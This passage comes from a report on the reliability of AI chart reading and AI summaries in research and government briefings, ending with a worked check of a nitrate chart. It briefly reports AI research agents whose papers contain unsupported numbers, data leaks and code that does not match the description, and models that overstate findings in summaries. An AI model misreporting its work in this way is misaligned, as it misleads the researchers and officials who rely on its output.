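Errors are correlated. If every task in VIALS had been equally hard, a model that was right 26.5% of the time would have succeeded in all three runs on about 2% of tasks. The best models did so on just under 17%, because they tended to succeed on the same tasks from run to run. Different models also fail on the same plots. In QCalEval, all 17 general models nearly always misclassified the outcome in 24 of the 87 types of situation, and all 24 were failed experiments. If each model had missed 60% of situations independently, all 17 would have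 missed only about one situation in 6,000.

When an agent's reading errors are correlated, it is more likely to read every figure correctly, but its mistakes are harder to notice. In the extreme case, the ten readings would all be right in 95% of projects and all be wrong in the other 5%. The agent would then reach the right conclusion much more often than 60% of the time. But when it failed, its ten wrong readings could agree with each other, so nobody would see an inconsistency.

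Some errors don't change the conclusion. An agent choosing between two methods only needs to see which did better, so it can misread both scores by a few points and still choose correctly. If each reading has a 95% chance of being right and only four of the ten could change the conclusion, the chance of reaching the right conclusion would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Later steps can also catch mistakes. In *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025) had a vision-language model compare an agent's plots with what a scientist would expect from the physics, so that the agent could correct its analysis. If such checks caught and fixed half of all misreadings, the chance of ten correct readings would rise from 60% to 78%. But a check based on expected results could also lead an agent to change a correct result because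 it was unexpected.

Choosing the best of many results makes a misread figure more likely to affect the outcome. Suppose ten versions of an experiment work equally well, and a model misreads each plot as a large improvement 5% of the time. A system that picks the version that looks best will pick a misread one in about 40% of searches. AI Scientist-v2 is less exposed to this error because it also compares the recorded scores.

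### What audits of AI-written papers count

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check. A different model rejudged 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the first judge had, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

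Researchers also traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A simple check that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

The study did not count misread plots separately, and they could fall into either group. If a model misjudges the height of a bar, it will usually report a number that appears nowhere in the files. If it swaps two lines, it reports a real number from the wrong run, which looks the same as a copying error.

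Other audits focus on code. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a study of whether agents' files support their papers, found at least one inconsistency in 28 of 96 sets of files. The most common problems were code that differed substantially from the paper's description (10 cases) and leaks of data or labels (7).

A newer research system, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), includes audit agents that help people check its work. To test them, its developers put 36 errors into a paper the system had written and asked machine learning researchers to find them, some with the audit agents and some without. If the planted errors included misread plots, the same method could measure how often people notice them.

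### When the system already has the data

A research agent generally has little need to read single values from its own plots, because it has the numbers behind them. In the test on biology figures, an agent was more accurate and cost less to run when it used the source tables instead of the figures.

But the data help only if the step that needs a number takes it from the right place. AI Scientist-v2 had its result files throughout and still printed 0.35 for a value of about 0.23. The prompt for its writing step contains summaries and descriptions of figures, not the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers, which show that agents also pick the wrong value from files they do have. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the existing checks that a figure matches its data as weak, and as circular when the same family of models writes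 a caption and then judges it.

A plot can also show what is hard to see in a table of results. Software would calculate a crossing point for the two nearly flat lines whether or not the data contained a signal. An agent that took this number from a file would make the same mistake as GPT-5.4 and would be less likely to notice the scatter. A gel or microscope image may have no table of results until a person or program measures it.

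## Figures and AI summaries in briefings and policy documents

A research finding is usually shortened several times before it reaches a minister or a commander. An adviser condenses the report to a page, someone else reduces the page to bullet points, and the decision maker may read only the first bullet. AI models now do some of this work, and errors in their unchecked output have reached decision makers in governments and armed forces. The recorded errors concern text and sources, so they do not show how often models misread figures.

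### What officials give the models

Intelligence agencies were early users of AI summaries. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using a CIA tool called Osiris, according to Fortune (2024). It writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and answers analysts' follow-up questions. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, suggested treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", who can have great insights but also makes things up. In January 2025, the UK government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, including one for summarising policy and preparing briefings.

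Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI summary tool receives a document's charts or only its text. This depends on the product and the file, since some apps drop the charts from long PDFs. A chart description based only on the text repeats any exaggerations or gaps in what the text says about the chart.

### Invented sources in official documents

The best-documented failures are citations of research that does not exist. *Five times AI hallucinations embarrassed governments*, an article by Bhattacharya for the news site Rest of World, describes how South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it because the draft cited fake research. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and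 quality assurance. The Next Web reported that the chair of the parliamentary committee suggested the department "skip using ChatGPT this time".

Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany found a similar problem at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Bhattacharya reports that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one ENISA report were incorrect. A random sample of 20 footnotes would have had about a two in three chance of including an incorrect one. Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law and data ethics, blamed the agency's process, which in her view lacked a mandatory verification step and a clear rule for using AI.

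According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The invented sources appeared where the law required evidence and none was available, which suggests that such errors can favor the document's conclusion. However, a nonexistent source doesn't prove that AI wrote the text, since people also garble or invent references.

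Invented citations are also a problem in academic publishing, on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them, so an official can't assume that a source exists just because a published paper cites it.

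### A false report about a ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

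*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of how an analyst working for Special Operations Command used AI twice. The analyst first asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

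The second step added no evidence, but it made the claim more convincing. Military decision makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, as ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) points out. Officials found out about the chatbot only when they examined the intelligence behind the report. Someone could have stopped the error earlier, either when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer or when the report went into circulation.

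CNN found that organisations across the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying what the systems produce. The Pentagon was pushing for faster adoption that same year, and a strategy it released in January aims to make the military an "AI-first" force and speed up the use of intelligence.

The account relies on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and the other outlets repeat CNN's reporting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The model may have misunderstood an entry in the manifest, relied on an incorrect public source or overinterpreted an intercepted message. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the model misread a chart or an image.

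### Why a misread figure leaves less trace

Searches of news reports and official sources found no documented case in which an AI model misread a chart or map and the error reached a briefing or a decision. The closest case is an attack on a school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children in late February 2026. It happened during a war in which the US military used AI to suggest targets on a large scale. But according to The Decoder, citing the LA Times, the failure was that a human analyst's correct observation never reached the people choosing targets. The US had classified the building as a naval facility before it became a school. The analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

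The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that misread figures are rare in government, because misread figures are much harder to notice than invented citations. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for it, which takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the subject.

In the agency's nitrate chart, the North River stood at 46 milligrams per litre in 2025, with a band from 41 to 51. If a briefing gives the value as 41 and names the report it came from, a reader who looks up the source will find a real report with a chart of nitrate in that river. The chart even shows 41, as the lower edge of the band. To discover the error, the reader has to find the right page, follow the right line and estimate its height between two ticks. Checking that sources exist could therefore miss every misread value in a document, even if it caught every invented reference.

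Even a reader who finds a wrong number may not connect it with AI, because it looks like a typing mistake. The agency can correct it without anyone asking how it got there. An invented citation, by contrast, is a familiar sign that someone used a chatbot, so a journalist who finds one has a reason to ask about AI.

### Caveats that summaries drop

A summary with a real source and correct numbers can still mislead by presenting a finding as broader than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested for this in summaries of text without figures. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than its source.

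They counted a conclusion as broad if it recommended an action, used the present tense, or described a result as true of a whole group without a quantity such as "75%" or "many", as in "parental warmth is protective". The present tense extends a result beyond the people in the study.

In one example, the source reports that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The result applied to two weekly doses over 26 weeks, and the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients in its summary. The summary omitted the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a safety claim that is not in the quoted conclusion.

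Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of their summaries that contained one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
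| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, though they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat apps do not let users change this setting.

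People who summarise research for a living did better than the AI models. The researchers took 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not make significantly broader claims than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. These experts write for other experts, so a university press office might not do as well.

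The paper describes abstract summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the originals to contain a broad conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. Odds are the share of texts with a broad conclusion divided by the share without one, and they rise much faster than the share itself as that share approaches 100%. With the simple request, 89% of the model's summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the originals, or about four and a half times as many. The paper's statement that models were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts to generalise is also based on an odds ratio. An official who copied either phrase into a briefing would overstate the difference.

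The measure also mixes serious changes with trivial ones. For the four older models, the number of summaries counted as broader than their source equaled the number that had moved from the past to the present tense, under every prompt. A summary saying that coffee "does not" increase extra heartbeats, where the source said it "did not", counts as much as the one about dulaglutide. Changes from a finding to a recommendation, which matter most to officials, were rare, appearing in 1.5% to 3% of these models' summaries with the simple request. The researchers checked only whether the source had made the broader claims, not whether the evidence supported them.

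Searches found no repeat of the study with GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and most of them generalised more than their predecessors. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on people's ratings is the cause, as Oamen and colleagues proposed for invented labels. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, generalised less than ChatGPT-4o, so there is no clear trend to extend to current models.

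A government trial found related weaknesses. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, had its staff and Llama 2 70B summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know which summaries came from the model gave the staff summaries 81% of the available points and the model's summaries 47%. They found that the model's summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context, and warned that such summaries could create extra work because people would have to go back to the originals. The trial did not test charts because Llama 2 accepts only text. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the model was already behind the best ones at the time, but few governments have compared AI and staff summaries this carefully.

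### From a figure to a headline

One of the abstracts Peters and Chin-Yee used comes from *Association of Bariatric Surgery With Cancer Risk and Mortality in Adults With Obesity* (Aminian et al., 2022), which compared 5,053 patients who had weight-loss surgery with 25,265 similar patients who did not. Its main figure has one curve for each group, showing the share of patients who had developed one of 13 obesity-related cancers. After ten years, the curves reach 2.9% with surgery and 4.9% without. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87).

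The table shows how the figure might shrink before it reaches a decision maker. The wording is invented, but every number comes from the study.

| Version | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | After ten years, 2.9% of patients who had surgery and 4.9% of similar patients who did not had developed an obesity-related cancer. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. | The confidence interval and how the gap developed over time |
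| Bullet | Weight-loss surgery was associated with a 32% lower risk of obesity-related cancer. | Also the two rates, the ten-year period and the warning about other causes |
| Headline | Weight-loss surgery cuts cancer risk by a third | Also the type of cancer and the word "associated" |

The confidence interval is the first detail lost. It corresponds to a reduction of between 13% and 47%, so "a third" is near the middle of a wide range. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for the surgery to prevent cancer would want to consider the decision at both ends of that range.

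Omitting the two rates matters even more. The gap of 2 percentage points means one fewer cancer for every 50 operations over ten years, if the surgery caused the whole difference. The headline would fit equally well if the rates were 29% and 49%, but then only five operations would be needed to prevent one cancer. The ministry can't tell from the bullet or the headline which case it faces, though the programme would cost ten times as much per cancer prevented with the smaller gap.

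The headline also presents an association as a cause. Patients who had surgery may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for, such as how closely they followed medical advice. The bullet is still accurate because it says "associated", but it omits the reason that word matters. The next person or model to shorten it may well replace "was associated with a lower risk" with "cuts", which is shorter and seems to mean the same.

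Peters and Chin-Yee counted DeepSeek's summary of the abstract as broader than the source because it changed "was" to "is", even though it kept the word "associated". But the sentence they quote from the abstract's conclusion describes cancer only as "significantly" less common after surgery and doesn't give the size of the difference. A model can therefore repeat an abstract's conclusion almost word for word and still leave out the number an official needs.

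Giving the model the figure would restore the two rates but could remove the warning about causes. Curves from an observational study look the same as curves from a randomised trial, which assigns patients to surgery by chance, making a gap between the groups much stronger evidence of cause. The title, caption and methods section show which kind of study it was, but a model given only a cropped image of the chart does not receive them.

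## Which checks catch a misread figure

A user who doubts a sentence about a chart can check it against the data, have the model measure the image, redraw the chart, ask a second model, or ask a person to look. Working from the data probably prevents the most misreadings, and a quick look by a colleague probably prevents the fewest. This ranking is approximate because researchers have tested the checks on different material.

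### Working from the data

Many statistical offices publish a spreadsheet with each chart, and some journals ask for the data behind each figure. A model that receives the table doesn't have to estimate heights from the chart. The column headings may also show whether a number is a standard error or the end of a 95% interval, which the model can't tell from the picture alone. If there is no table, a program can often recover exact values from a vector figure.

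In the test on biology figures, an agent was more accurate with the source tables than with the figures. Results on OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins, suggest a similar pattern. Anthropic reports a score of 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 working from text that a program had already extracted. Databricks, which created the benchmark, got 57.9% from Claude Fable 5 reading the pages as images. The models and the test software differed, so the 9-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of using images instead of text.

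Extracting text from a PDF can also introduce errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) cites a result in which the older GPT-4 extracted data with 68.8% accuracy when software had converted the PDFs and 100% when people had selected the text by hand. A table copied from a PDF may have lost a minus sign or shifted a column, so the original spreadsheet is a safer source.

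A model can still take the wrong row from a correct table or use a file that the agency has since revised. Some published figures also don't match their own data. Comparing two or three plotted points with the table takes a minute and would expose most of these mismatches. It would not expose an unsupported conclusion, because neither a table nor a chart of nitrate levels, for example, shows what caused them.

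### Letting the model measure

With tools, a model can find the pixel positions of two ticks and a line, then calculate the line's value. Anthropic ran the Chartography benchmark with and without two tools, a cropping function and a workspace where the model could run code on the image file. Each score is an average of five runs at the highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Reduction in wrong answers |
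|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 76% |

Tools mattered more than the choice of model. Opus 5 with tools scored almost twice as high as Fable 5.1 without them. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points when neither had tools, but by only about 3 when both did. Anthropic also found that cropping and analysing the image with code can be much more cost-effective than reasoning alone.

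The newest models need tools less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scores 73.4% on Chartography without tools, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5%. Anthropic gives no score with tools for Fable 5.2, but tools could add at most 27 points, compared with the 44 they added for Fable 5.1. They could still help considerably, since the model gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong without them.

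Measuring helps much less when the numbers are printed in the document. GDP.pdf, another Surge AI benchmark, has 100 tasks based on professional documents, such as reading dosage tables that span several pages or reconciling figures from quarterly filings. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them, while Fable 5 rose from 82.7% without tools to 87.1% with them. An office that mostly summarises text and tables can therefore expect a small gain at best.

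A model's score can also rise because of changes to the software around it. Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026), in *IMPROVING VLMs on Scientific Chart analysis via autonomous evolution*, left three small open models unchanged and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the program that runs them. In a typical round, Gemini received the program and six of its wrong answers, then proposed one edit, such as a change to the prompt, the maximum answer length or the code that cleans up answers. The system kept the best versions and edited them further. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 16.6% to 41.3%.

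Much of this gain came from the format of the answers. The grader accepted only exact matches, so it rejected a correct number inside a sentence. Qwen3-VL-2B's score on ChartQA rose from 0.5% to 55.7%, but a person would have understood some of the answers the grader had rejected. Changing the format cannot correct a real misreading, such as when the same model gave the highest tick on an axis as 58 instead of 60. SmolVLM2 already gave short answers on CharXiv, and its score there rose by only 2.3 points.

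A precise measurement can still be wrong. If code measures the lower edge of an uncertainty band instead of the line, the result will be just as exact, and a reading of "41.0" may look more trustworthy than "about 41". A model that crops a panel may cut off the legend or the footnote with the units. Users should ask to see the measured positions, because a model with access to tools may still look at the figure once and answer without measuring.

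### Redrawing the chart

Another check is to plot the extracted values and compare the new chart with the original. If the model read 41 where the original line is at 46, the new line will be visibly lower at that point. Polak and Morgan's extraction method includes this step.

The closest measurement of how much such a comparison helps comes from BenchCAD, a benchmark of industrial parts in which a model sees pictures of a part from several sides and writes code that rebuilds it. The score is the volume that the original and the copy share divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. Anthropic notes that performance rises most when models can inspect their intermediate results. The tools also let the model crop and measure the pictures, so comparison may account for only part of the gain.

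A model that compares two charts visually can miss small differences. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance when charts* describes a benchmark in which automated ratings of charts agreed well with experts' ratings (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers still warn that automated scoring may miss slight overlaps or differences in colour. A 2% misreading moves a mark by only a few pixels, so a program that overlays the charts and measures the gaps is a better check.

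Redrawing also misses any mistake the model repeats when it redraws the chart. Suppose a model takes a logarithmic axis for linear and reads the point halfway between the ticks for 10 and 100 as 55. If it redraws the chart with a linear axis from 10 to 100, the point lands halfway up again and the charts seem to match. On a logarithmic axis, 55 would lie 74% of the way up, and the mistake would be obvious. Whoever redraws the chart should copy the axes from the original instead of relying on the model's description of them.

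The check can't reveal a wrong interpretation of error bars, because a bar that extends 2 units each way looks the same whether it stands for a standard error or a standard deviation. If the model swaps the names of the treated and control groups, both lines will still be in the right place and only the legend will differ.

### Asking a second model

In systematic reviews, two people often extract the same data independently and then resolve any discrepancies. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 48 fields for eight papers on repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. An orthopaedic surgery resident graded the answers against data that two medical students had extracted and the resident had verified. The models took 27 and 36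 minutes and cost $3.22 in total.

Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields (82%), both were partly correct in 28, and both were wrong in 15. They got different grades in the other 26. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in the paper's results table add up to 339 (88.3%).

The models' errors overlapped far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.2 fell short of a fully correct answer in 56 fields and Gemini in 58. If these failures were independent, both models would have fallen short in 56 × 58 / 384, or about 8 fields, but they did so in 45. Some overlap is unsurprising, because some fields are harder than others and a mistake in the reference data would make both models look wrong. The overlap still limits what comparing the models' answers can find. The researchers counted 342 fields in which the models gave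 the same correct or partly correct response, so about 27 of the matching answers were incomplete, and a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss them all.

Most of the incomplete answers lacked a minor detail, such as the range around an average, which a person can fill in quickly. The study covered whole papers and did not score figures separately, so it doesn't show how often two models make the same mistake with a chart.

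Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they read a figure correctly if they tend to make the same errors. In an invented example, two models each misread 10% of charts. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over ten plausible wrong values, they would agree on the right value in 81% of charts and on the same wrong value in 0.1%, so about 1 in 800 matching answers would be wrong. If instead half of each model's errors came from charts that mislead both models in the same way, they would agree on a wrong value in about 5% of charts, and 1 in 18 matching answers would be wrong.

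Different models can misread a chart in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' test, half of the 16 models gave the same wrong value for one bar, so two models picked at random would both have given that value 23% of the time.

Gong and colleagues describe an earlier trial with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, in which answers were 94% accurate when the models agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. Invented answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Two models rarely invent the same value, so comparing their answers should catch invented values better than misreadings caused by the chart itself. A second reading is more informative if it uses a different method, for example if one model measures the image and the other takes the value from the paper's text.

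Another check is to ask a model to review finished values, but this did badly in one test. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of data from them. They had planted 39 errors in the table, such as wrong publication dates and entries moved to the wrong column or document. The model found two of them. Current models may do much better than this one did in autumn 2024, but a reply of "no errors found" means little until someone has tested the checker on known errors.

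### Having a person check

A person who checks the summary against the figure can catch every kind of error, including a conclusion that the data don't support. Reading only the summary is a much weaker check, because a sentence with a wrong value can still make sense.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Vivekanantha and colleagues warn reviewers about it and cite a study by Gartlehner and colleagues in which Claude models extracted data and people then verified it. The verified data was 91% accurate, so about 9% still had errors. The study doesn't show how many of the model's errors the reviewers caught, or how well they would have done with charts.

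An office can measure how well its own review catches misread figures by taking 20 correct sentences about charts, changing the value in ten of them, and asking colleagues to review all 20 as part of their normal work. If they catch five of the ten, the review misses about half of such errors, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

The order of work probably matters too. A reviewer who sees the model's "41" before looking at the chart may find the lower edge of the band and stop there. Writing down a reading first and then comparing it with the model's is safer but takes longer, so it suits the few numbers on which a decision depends. Reviewers can check a random sample of the rest.

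Suppose a share p of all readings are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen readings contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. For a large sample of size n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Readings checked, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
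|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

A review team that extracts 400 values and finds no error in a random sample of 60 could still have around 20 wrong values in its data, or 5%. If the team finds one error in the sample, that upper bound rises to about 8%.

The rule holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the bound doubles, to an error rate of about 10% after 60 clean checks. The sample must also be random and cover the same kind of chart. Sixty correct readings of labelled bar charts are weak evidence about survival curves, so a team that uses both should sample each separately.

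### What institutions ask for

In 2025, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They should keep AI under human oversight and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. Deciding which line on a chart represents the treated group, or what an error bar stands for, seems to be such a judgement.

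Rules elsewhere are less settled. Gong and colleagues say that guidelines from medical journals and professional organisations vary and are still changing. In its AI playbook, also from 2025, the UK government tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

General rules of this kind leave each team to decide how to check a chart. "A human reviewed the output" could mean that someone measured every value the decision depends on, or that someone read the summary and found it plausible. Stewart-Evans and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a model to extract or review data also evaluate its performance and report the result. For figures, a useful record would list the page and panel each number came from, who or what read it, and how many readings a person checked against the original.

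### Checking one figure

Suppose a model summarises the chart of nitrate in the two rivers as follows: "The fertiliser limit cut nitrate in the North River to 41 mg per litre by 2025, comfortably within the legal limit of 50." An official can check this sentence in six steps.

1. The official starts with the axis and its units. The title reads "Nitrate, mg per litre", which is also the unit in the law. Some laboratories report only the nitrogen in nitrate, and on that scale the limit would be about 11.

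2. Next comes the scale. The ticks for 40, 45, 50 and 55 are 100 pixels apart, so the axis is linear. On a logarithmic axis, the gap between 50 and 55 would be about a fifth smaller than the gap between 40 and 45. The axis starts at 40, which makes the fall look steeper than it would on an axis from zero.

3. The legend gives the North River a solid line and the South River a dashed one. The official follows the solid line from 52 in 2021 to its end in 2025.

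4. To get the value, the official opens the image in a program that shows pixel positions, counted from the top. The tick for 45 is at 500, the tick for 50 is at 400, and the line in 2025 is at 480. The value is 45 + (500 − 480) / (500 − 400) × 5 = 46. The model's 41 would be at 580, which is the lower edge of the shaded band.

5. The caption identifies the band as a 95% confidence interval, and it runs from 41 to 51. If the band had shown one standard error on each side, the 95% interval would have run from about 36 to 56.

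6. Last, the official compares the claim with the figure. The interval reaches above 50, so "comfortably within the legal limit" is wrong even with the correct value. Nitrate also fell by 6 in the South River, where farms had no limit, so the chart does not show that the limit caused the fall.

The official replaces the sentence with "Nitrate in the North River was about 46 mg per litre in 2025 (95% interval 41 to 51), down from 52 in 2021. It fell by the same amount in the South River, which had no fertiliser limit."
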